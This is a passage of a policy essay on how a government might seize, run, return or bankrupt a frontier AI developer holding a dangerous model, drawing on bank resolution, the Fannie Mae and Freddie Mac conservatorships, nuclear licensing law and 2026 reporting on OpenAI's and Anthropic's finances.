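D's older models are the closest thing it has to a bank's current accounts. Customers have built products on them, and these models aren't the reason for the takeover. The state should keep them running without interruption and tell customers how long they will stay available. Otherwise customers may start looking for replacements on the day of the takeover.

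Officials could deny the public access to the dangerous model and still offer it to a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But fewer customers would mean less revenue, and officials would be choosing which companies got a powerful tool that their competitors couldn't have.

A takeover has its clearest advantage over a stop order in regulating internal use, because officials would control the logs that show what D's staff do with the model. They could then allow some uses and forbid others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. D's engineers might be allowed to use the model to look for holes in the company's own security but not to write code for training its successor. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, since a tool that makes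 D's computers run better also helps whatever D trains on them later.

The halt on training needs an exception for small repairs. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards of a model still on sale, D must be able to retrain it slightly. A cap on computing power could separate such repairs from training a stronger model. Meanwhile, the computers reserved for the next model could serve customers or run safety tests.

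If the state ever let large-scale training resume, it could use a procedure that Hastings-Woodhouse describes. The project would stop before training, after the first main stage of training, before internal use, and whenever the model was about to get access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe, and a board of experts would have to approve it by a supermajority. Between checkpoints, any engineer could halt a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. She acknowledges the risk of insider sabotage, which would be greater at D because some of the staff may oppose the takeover.

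A government may be better equipped than the company to guard the model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined foreign states from stealing weights. The state should send security staff to D, but it should not give its agencies copies of the weights, because each copy is another target. Deleting the weights would end the risk of theft but destroy an asset worth hundreds of billions, so officials should need a court's permission to do it unless a theft is already under way.

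Safety research should expand, partly because the state will need the results to decide when to give the company back. Researchers would work with the dangerous model on computers cut off from the internet. A separate team should judge the results, since people who want D released and people who want to keep control of it both have reasons to interpret the evidence in their own favor.

### Why selling D would not end the problem

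Resolution usually ends with a sale because the buyer has the capital the failed bank lacked. Suppose a healthy bank with 30 of capital buys Bank B, which has 1. B's loans are no better or worse than before, but its depositors now share the protection of much more capital, so they have little reason to run.

A buyer of D gets the same model and the same customers. The sale could still help a little, because a larger company may have better security and would have more to lose. If D did 3,000 of damage on its own, its owners could lose at most 800, while a buyer with another 2,000 of its own might lose up to 2,800. But the buyer would risk that larger loss only if it were liable for D's debts, and a well-advised buyer would avoid this by keeping D as a separate subsidiary.

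Officials could instead split the company, as Andorra's authorities split Banca Privada d'Andorra. They would move D's harmless products into a new company, return or sell it within months, and hold the dangerous model separately. The part of a bank that stays behind is worth little, so few people mind if winding it up takes years. D's leftover part would be worth 500 of the owners' 800 if the state ever allowed its sale, which is a lot to leave in official hands. The engineers in the new company would know how to rebuild the model, so the state would have to limit their training runs too.

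SVB's bridge bank needed only two weeks to find a buyer. A bridge company for D would have to wait for better safeguards or tests, which could take years or never come. The obvious alternative is to run D for a while and return it to its shareholders, as a conservator is supposed to do. The American government has tried this with two very large and profitable companies.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

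Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, bundle them and sell the bundles to investors, so the lenders can make more loans. Congress created Fannie Mae in 1938 and Freddie Mac in 1970, but private shareholders own them. By 2007 their portfolios totaled about $5 trillion, almost half of the American mortgage market. In 2008 they lost more than they had earned in the previous 37 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the most important ruling on the government takeover that followed.

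Congress created a new regulator that year, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which soon put both companies into conservatorship. The Treasury promised each of them up to $100 billion. In return it received a fixed quarterly dividend and senior preferred shares, which are paid before any other shares. According to Georgetown's Steers Center, officials presented the conservatorship as a temporary "time-out". However, the terms gave the government control and almost all of the future profit.

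The companies repeatedly had to draw money from the Treasury to pay the Treasury its dividend. In August 2012 FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a quarterly payment of the companies' entire net worth above a small reserve. Business then improved, and the companies generated over $200 billion in net worth in the following years, nearly all of which they had to hand over. *Three Views of the Administrative State* (Nielson 2021) quotes someone at the Supreme Court hearing who described the shareholders' complaint as being that the government had nationalised their company.

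The shareholders argued that FHFA had agreed to this profit sweep just as the companies were about to recover. The Supreme Court replied that FHFA could reasonably be cautious about profit forecasts. The law also allowed the conservator to act in the best interests of the companies "or the Agency", which the Court took to include the public it serves. The Court therefore concluded that FHFA had stayed within its powers and that courts could not interfere.

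The shareholders did better with a claim for money. A jury found that FHFA had improperly changed the share agreements and awarded them $612 million, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the verdict on 24 July 2026 (Perera, *Fannie, Freddie Investors' $612M Trial Win Affirmed*, 2026). With interest the judgment comes to about $812 million, and in October the court refused to rehear the case (Asianet Newsable, *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*, 2026). The judgment is under half a percent of the $200 billion, though the two figures measure different things. The appeal court ruled almost fourteen years after the sweep began, and the award was too small to have deterred the sweep.

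The Treasury ended the sweep while the Supreme Court was considering the case. FHFA's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows two healthy businesses. Fannie Mae earned $14.4 billion in 2025 and Freddie Mac $10.7 billion, and together they had about $179 billion of equity. Both companies may keep their profits until they meet FHFA's capital requirements, which the Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance* (2026) puts at a combined $328 billion. At 2025 profits, filling the gap would take six years if the requirement stayed the same. Freddie Mac's shortfall grew in 2025 even though its equity rose by almost $11 billion.

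The Treasury's shares are a bigger obstacle. They entitle it to about $400 billion, more than twice what the two companies are worth on paper, before other shareholders get anything. The investor Michael Burry thinks converting this claim into ordinary shares would shrink the existing shareholders' portion by at least 90 percent. FHFA said in 2024 that the Treasury would have to settle outstanding issues before the conservatorships could end, according to National Mortgage News' *Congress must act to fix Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, FHFA says*.

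The Trump administration has said it wants to release the companies. *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (Martinez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 analysts expected more delay because FHFA's director had taken on a second job as intelligence chief. In October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put off the question of ownership until 2027 or 2028 and said the priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to the government's borrowing costs. By mid-November, *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) treated the plan as a failure. Both companies are still under public control eighteen years after the time-out began.

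This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The law gave the companies 30 days to challenge the appointment of a conservator but set no deadline for ending the conservatorship. The regulator that runs the companies also sets the capital they need to get out of it, and it adopted the current requirement in 2020, twelve years after taking over. Meanwhile mortgages stayed available and the Treasury had a valuable claim, so waiting had few bad consequences for any official.

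Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed public money to survive, so the Treasury could reasonably ask for something in return. D needs none, which favours its owners, because the government would not have that justification for sweeping its profits. But the government would find it at least as convenient to hold D, a profitable company that needs no support, as it did to hold Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

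### The power to run a nuclear plant

American law also lets the government take over a private business because it is dangerous. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), the nuclear regulator may revoke a plant's licence if the operator lied in its application, broke the rules, or is found to have conditions that would have justified refusing the licence. The regulator may then immediately take back the plant's "special nuclear material", such as plutonium and enriched uranium.

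If the regulator finds that a case is of extreme importance to national defence or to public health and safety, it may take the material, or enter the plant and operate it, before going through the usual legal procedures. It must pay just compensation for using the plant. Under another section of the U.S. Code, if the public needs a plant's output, the regulator can take possession of the plant after revoking its licence and keep it running for as long as it thinks necessary, or until a new licence takes effect. Anyone whose interests are affected can ask for a hearing.

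This is a better model for D than a bank conservatorship in some respects. The regulator can remove the dangerous material without taking the plant, just as officials might take control of the model files and leave D's offices and older products alone. It can revoke a licence because of the operator's conduct, which fits a company that has refused an inspection. The new licence also gives the state a way out, since someone else can run the plant again once they qualify.

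Drafters of an AI law should leave out two features of the Act. First, the regulator decides how long "necessary" is, so this power, too, has no fixed end. Second, the regulator can keep a plant running for its own "production program" as well as for the public's needs. The Commission that first held the power also made nuclear material for the government, so it could have seized a plant for safety reasons and kept it for its output. Similar wording in an AI law would let an agency keep control of D because the agency found the model useful.

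A reactor would also be easier to make safe than D. It makes electricity, which is harmless, so a careful operator can remove most of the danger and still deliver the product. D's most valuable product is itself dangerous, so careful management wouldn't be enough.

### A state that wants what it has seized

Several parts of the American government wanted Anthropic's models before anyone proposed taking over the company. Once officials controlled D, they could use its model without negotiating. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government-run AI project to aim mainly at reaching advanced AI before America's adversaries, and she warns that fear of losing that race could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when safety tests are inconclusive. She also notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. A takeover law could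 reduce the temptation by barring agencies from using the dangerous model while the state controls D. Agencies would lose some legitimate uses, such as finding flaws in the government's own software, but Congress could allow those one at a time.

Money could pull officials the same way. If the state pays D's owners a rent of 64 a year and D earns only 17 with its dangerous model switched off, the takeover costs taxpayers 47 a year. Switching the model back on would cut this to 22. If the state has bought D outright for 800, it can recover its money only if officials find the model safe enough to sell. The officials who judge the model's safety should therefore not be responsible for the bill.

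A government can face a milder version of this conflict just by owning some shares. In 2025 the American government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without getting a board seat. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked President Trump in the autumn of 2026 whether he would do something similar with those two companies, he answered "I might". OpenAI had already discussed giving the government 5 percent, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Sam Altman's idea was for every leading American developer to put a similar share into a fund for the public, modelled on the one that pays Alaska's residents a yearly dividend from oil.

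The newsletter writer scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake* (2026), objects that a government with shares in an AI developer would lose money whenever it held back a model. A state that owns shares in a bank or an oil field seldom has this problem, because it wants the bank to be solvent and the oil to flow. But as a regulator of AI, it sometimes has to stop a profitable product. If a six-month delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the public's stake would fall by about $4.3 billion, and the fund's managers would have a duty to point that out.

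The mechanism is plausible, but a 5 percent stake is a weak version of it, because the government already shares in these companies' profits through a 21 percent corporate tax. Suppose that halting D's dangerous model costs the company 25 a year in profit, and that rivals gain 15 of it as customers move to them. The table shows the state's loss through the stake and through the tax separately.

| The state's interest | Yearly loss if D's model is halted |
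|---|---|
| A 21 percent tax on every company's profits | 2.1 |
| 5 percent of D | 1.25 |
| 5 percent of every developer | 0.5 |
| 50 percent of D | 12.5 |
| All of D | 25 |

So small stakes are a worry mostly because losses on them are easy to see. A share price falls in public on the day of the order, while a drop in tax revenue goes unnoticed. The incentive to protect the company becomes serious at 50 percent, the share Senator Sanders wants, and is greatest in a full takeover. Equal stakes in every developer would give the state less reason to protect D in particular, but more reason to resist a slowdown of the whole industry. Anthropic has suggested taxing the AI sector to fund a public dividend. This avoids ties to any single company, but a state that relied on the tax would still lose from a general slowdown.

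### The arguments over state control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of this. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, from "soft" nationalisation through shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that both assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which many firms have to try and many have to fail, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed. He argues that a government that part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms deserved support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were socially desirable. He also sees dangers for free speech and national competitiveness, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply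 to everyone.

People who want more public control have at least three reasons. Sanders wants the public to have a share of wealth that it helped to create. His bill would cover any AI company with more than $200 million in annual revenue, put a seven-member commission in charge of the shares and pay every American a yearly dividend. The commission on China wanted the United States to win a race. The safety argument, which Hastings-Woodhouse lays out without endorsing centralisation, is that competition undermines each company's precautions. She observes that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival overtakes it. A single public project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it.

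The first two reasons do little to support a takeover of D, because a dividend requires D to keep growing and a race requires it to keep training. The safety argument is more relevant, but it works only if the state controls every developer close to the frontier. If the state took over D alone, D's rivals would compete as hard as before and could try to win its customers.

Thierer's argument about discovery is strong against running the whole industry from Washington, and fairly strong against the state owning shares that lead it to favour particular firms. It matters less if the state holds one company out of several for a year, because the others can go on experimenting. It would matter again if the state used that year to build D's next model, since the government would then be competing against companies it also regulates. This is another reason to halt training at D during the takeover,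 and to write the halt into the statute.

### Rules for giving the company back

Three kinds of exit rule could prevent an open-ended conservatorship like Fannie Mae's: a fixed term, renewal only by the legislature, and release once somebody finds that the company is safe. Each fails in a different way when used alone.

A fixed term of, say, one year gives staff and customers a date to plan around, and it removes the official's easiest option, which is to do nothing. But the danger may outlast the term, or D's owners could cooperate for the year and then refuse inspections again. The law can deal with both problems by letting control of the company and control of the model end at different times. D would return to its owners after a year, while the stop order on the dangerous model and the inspectors' access to D's logs would continue until the regulator ended them. If the owners refused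 inspections again, the takeover would restart.

Requiring the legislature to renew a takeover works only if the takeover ends when legislators do nothing. The conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continue by default, so they have stayed in place while Congress has discussed the companies' future for most of two decades. If D's release were the default, officials who wanted another year would have to explain why in public, and the legislature would have to vote. A divided Congress could then release a dangerous company by accident. Guaranteeing a vote that no committee could block would reduce that risk, and the stop order, which would outlast the takeover, would limit the harm.

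Returning D to its owners only after a safety finding is the easiest rule to get wrong, though it sounds the most sensible. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a project to proceed only if it can show that the next step is safe, and she admits that convincing safety cases for much more advanced models may not be possible yet. Her rule is a good one for deciding whether to train or release a model. If it also governed D's return, the owners might wait forever for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

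The finding should instead match the reason for the takeover. If the state seized D because its managers refused an inspection, it needs to find that D now admits inspectors, has repaired its security and has a board that obeys orders. An outside examiner could check those things in a few weeks, and the owners could help bring them about, for example by electing new directors. The law should also fix the test on the first day, so that officials cannot make it harder as D gets closer to passing, the way Freddie Mac's capital requirement has risen.

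Someone independent has to make the finding. In the Fannie Mae case, the Supreme Court also struck down the rule that stopped the President from firing FHFA's single director at will, so an American law could not rely on a protected agency head to release D against a president's wishes. A court could make the finding instead. The owners might have the right to apply every six months, and the state would have to prove that D still failed the test. Judges would be comparing an inspector's report with a written list, which is much closer to their usual work than judging what a model can do.

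## When a dangerous developer is also running out of money

Developer D has had plenty of money in every example so far. If it were close to failing, it would be much more like Bank B. Its owners would have little left to defend, its managers couldn't pay for a long court fight, and the state wouldn't have to pay $800 billion.

The case for overriding the owners would also be stronger, because they would be more willing to gamble with other people's safety. Take the earlier example of a model that would add 100 to D's value unless it caused a disaster that ruined the company. With a stake of 800, the owners expect to gain from releasing it only if the chance of disaster is below about 11 percent, but with a stake of 5, they expect to gain at any chance below about 95 percent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists financial distress among the conditions that distort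 how much care a firm takes, along with having too few assets to pay for the harm it causes and expecting a government bailout. A failing developer could easily meet all three.

### Nationalising what the market rejects

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the companies have a weak business. Frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much like one another, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly behind. If investors decide that the companies will never pay off and they collapse, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split each in two. A public body like the national laboratories would develop the models under the oversight of Congress. The computers would be run by something like a water or electricity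 utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices.

| | Bank resolution | Schneier and Sanders's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' stake | Almost nothing left | Almost nothing left |
| Consent | The law overrides the owners | An appeal to the companies' founding mission |
| Staff | Extra pay for staying a few weeks | Civil-service pay |
| Price | At least what an insolvency would have paid | No "golden parachute" for investors or executives, but no method of valuation |
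| Purpose | Keep vital services running, then sell | Permanent public ownership |

The plan resembles resolution mainly in the first row. On consent, Schneier and Sanders say that both companies must in theory put their mission before profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, describes a weaker duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and no economic value, so a falling share price would not reduce their control. A government would still need a law or a bankruptcy court to remove them.

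Civil-service pay might work if the whole industry had collapsed, because D's researchers, like SVB's staff, would have few other employers to go to. If only D had failed, its rivals would hire its best researchers. Schneier and Sanders accept that some people would leave.

Their plan also doesn't depend on whether a company is dangerous. It would apply to a failed company with harmless models but not to a thriving one with dangerous models. They would limit training according to its public costs and benefits, which might slow the most worrying work. But they want to save the companies because many people use their products, and a public agency with that purpose would be reluctant to switch off a popular model.

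*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, from the American policy group New Consensus, offers a more detailed plan for an AI bust. Large AI companies that failed would automatically become public utilities, and levies on the industry would pay for the conversion. The state would pay only for physical infrastructure and "proven intellectual property", not for expected growth. Automatic conversion would reduce the scope for forbearance, though somebody would still have to decide when a company had failed. The price rule is less strict than it sounds, because model weights, the hardest asset to price, could count as proven intellectual property. The levies would also fall due when D's rivals were themselves short of money.

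New Consensus argues that the disorderly failure of a big AI provider would now threaten the economy and national security much as a bank failure threatens credit. But Schneier and Sanders say the companies might fail because their models are nearly interchangeable, and if so, a failed developer's customers can move to another one. Some users can evidently switch quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models' share of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August.

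The danger to suppliers is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason to prepare them and their lenders for losses, and it doesn't require the state to keep D's dangerous model running. Google and Amazon, for example, own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI falls short of expectations, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue doesn't arrive.

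### Whether a developer could fail

OpenAI looks more fragile than Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast, largely because its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a weak debut. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade.

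Investors have become more cautious. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion after lowering its target from $30 billion, and that its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI has postponed its IPO until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

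OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that it will burn $45 billion this year and $40 billion in 2027. At that rate the money would last about three years. But the 2027 figure assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and spending still followed the forecast, OpenAI would burn about $95 billion a year and run out in roughly sixteen months. This is a pessimistic case, since OpenAI would surely cut spending before then, and it relies on leaked numbers.

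Anthropic's finances are stronger, and its figures come from a legal filing. Its operating loss fell from $2.14 billion in the first half of 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and computing costs fell from 201 percent of revenue to 55 percent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The headline net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge, because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and the shares had risen in value. In June, before the share offering, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

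Estimates of how much computing Anthropic has promised to buy range from $417 billion to $807 billion. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives the higher figure, which includes contracts the company can cancel. Yeni Şafak calculates that the lower figure is nearly thirteen years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, but it is only about six years at the third-quarter rate. thezvi cites about $450 billion in cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which can't be canceled. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, just under $70 billion a year, would cover these payments. If sales fell by a third, revenue would barely cover $45 billion a year, with almost nothing left for other costs.

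Sales could fall quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and five customers provide about a quarter of the total. Soha's *Anthropic hướng tới IPO kỷ lục* (2026) reports that Amodei once warned that misjudging the timing of demand by about a year could bankrupt the company.

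But the 80 percent figure probably overstates the danger. Customers move to a new model when one is released, but without one most would keep using the old model until a rival's was clearly better. Anthropic also held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, gave up much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, mentions this to show how small the later six-week delay was. The episode also shows that a developer can survive a four-month halt to its best model while its business is growing.

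### How a safety order could cause the failure

The earlier examples assumed that a ban on D's dangerous model would end the model's costs along with its sales, so D lost only the model's profit of 25 a year and still earned 17. Suppose instead that the model brings in 75 of sales and uses 50 of computing, and that D has to pay for the computing whether it uses it or not. A ban then costs D 75 a year and turns its profit of 42 into a loss of 33, unless it can rent the spare computers to somebody else.

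| Share of the computing cost that D recovers | D's yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7 |
| 66% | 0 |
| 50% | −8 |
| None | −33 |

D's rivals would probably pay well for the computers during a boom. In a bust, those rivals would have spare computers of their own, so an order that D could survive one year might ruin it the next.

jhallard describes a similar sequence that starts with a dispute over safeguards. A public fight with the government and the loss of senior researchers make investors worry that the state might seize what the company has built. Its valuation falls, so it can't easily raise new money, and the computing contracts that it signed in better times start to look unaffordable. All this happens before the government has seized a single chip.

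The developer's suppliers are too important for the government to let the developer fail, so the government guarantees its loans and computing contracts. In return, the government gets seats on the board, regular reports and more classified work. jhallard calls this the "bailout trap". The new board can then replace a chief executive who resists. But the government's procedures slow the company so much that the government ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

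Events in 2026 are evidence against this scenario, at least for Anthropic. The government blacklisted the company and later made it switch off its two best models, yet its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to well over $1 trillion in November. But neither measure affected most of its sales, and it had little need for new money. OpenAI does need new money, so a long halt to its main product would be more likely to start the sequence.

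Banca Privada d'Andorra lost its partners within days of FinCEN's accusation, and the regulator declared it not viable about six weeks later. A developer would fail more slowly, because its shareholders can't withdraw their money as depositors can, only sell their shares to somebody else, and its suppliers have signed contracts that last for years. If D had 66 in cash and lost 33 a year, it would last two years. Officials would have plenty of time to see that their order was ruining the company, and less excuse for letting that happen by accident.

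### Preventing a cheap purchase

A stop order could let a government buy a thriving D more cheaply, and an order that ruined D might let the government gain control without buying the company. A desperate board could give up control of a business once worth 800 in return for a guarantee of 33 a year. Because the board would have signed the deal, the government could argue that it had taken no property. If D became insolvent instead, the "no creditor worse off" rule would not protect the owners, since they would get nothing in a liquidation.

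A takeover law could deal with this by requiring the valuer to ignore the effects of the government's own orders, unless a court had found those orders justified on the evidence that officials held at the time. Northern Rock's valuer similarly had to ignore the effects of the state's help. D's owners would be due 800 if the order was unjustified, but would bear the loss if it was justified, even if they lost everything. The rule would also have to cover rescue deals, for example by letting the owners ask a court to review any deal that gave the state control within two years of an order.

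This would also make officials more hesitant. If they expected D to fail and come under state control, and saw a 70 percent chance that a court would uphold their order, the expected bill would be 240. That would usefully deter a government with other motives, but it could also delay an honest one.

Lending D money without taking control would be cheaper. While a court reviewed the order, the state could lend D enough to pay for its idle computers, at a market interest rate and on the condition that the loan be repaid before shareholders receive anything. Six months of loans would total about 16.5. But developers that expected such loans would have less reason to avoid dangerous models or to negotiate contracts they could cancel, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". The loans should therefore stop when the court upholds the order, after which D would have to cut its costs or fail.

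### The model files in bankruptcy

If D failed, American bankruptcy law would treat the weights of its dangerous model as an asset to sell. In a reorganisation, the company's managers normally stay in charge while a court protects it from its creditors. They can sell assets with the approval of the judge, who mostly considers whether the sale is fair and the price good. In a liquidation, a trustee sells everything to repay creditors. In either case, the highest bidder might be a company with weak security and no interest in safeguards.

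New Consensus worries about a sale to foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists. The federal government can already block foreign purchases on national security grounds, so the larger gap is in its power over sales to American buyers. The model weights would also be at risk before any sale. A bankrupt company may not be able to pay its security engineers, and copies of the weights may sit on the computers of a cloud company it has stopped paying.

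Bankruptcy law does protect public safety to some extent. In 1986, in a case about a site contaminated with waste oil, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. Regulators can also keep enforcing safety rules against a bankrupt company. But both protections require an existing rule that covers the hazard. Without a law on who may hold a highly capable model's weights, a regulator could do little at a bankruptcy auction except object or bid.

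A takeover law should therefore include a power that applies when a developer files for bankruptcy. The authority would take custody of any model above the capability threshold, recover the cost of guarding it from the company before other creditors are paid, and decide who is fit to buy it. The nuclear regulator can similarly take back a plant's plutonium when it revokes the operator's licence.

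This would cost far less than taking over D while it was thriving. Suppose D's suppliers claim 200 for the computing contracts that it can no longer honour, which brings its debts to 240. Its other parts fetch 90 and the weights would fetch 30 from the highest bidder, so the creditors would get 50 cents in the dollar. If the best approved buyer pays only 12 for the weights, they get 42.5 cents, and the state could make up the difference for 18. The "no creditor worse off" rule is easy to apply here because the company is already insolvent, so the valuer doesn't have to imagine an insolvency. If no buyer is fit to hold the model, the state could pay the creditors the full 30 and keep the weights locked away, or ask the court for permission to delete them.
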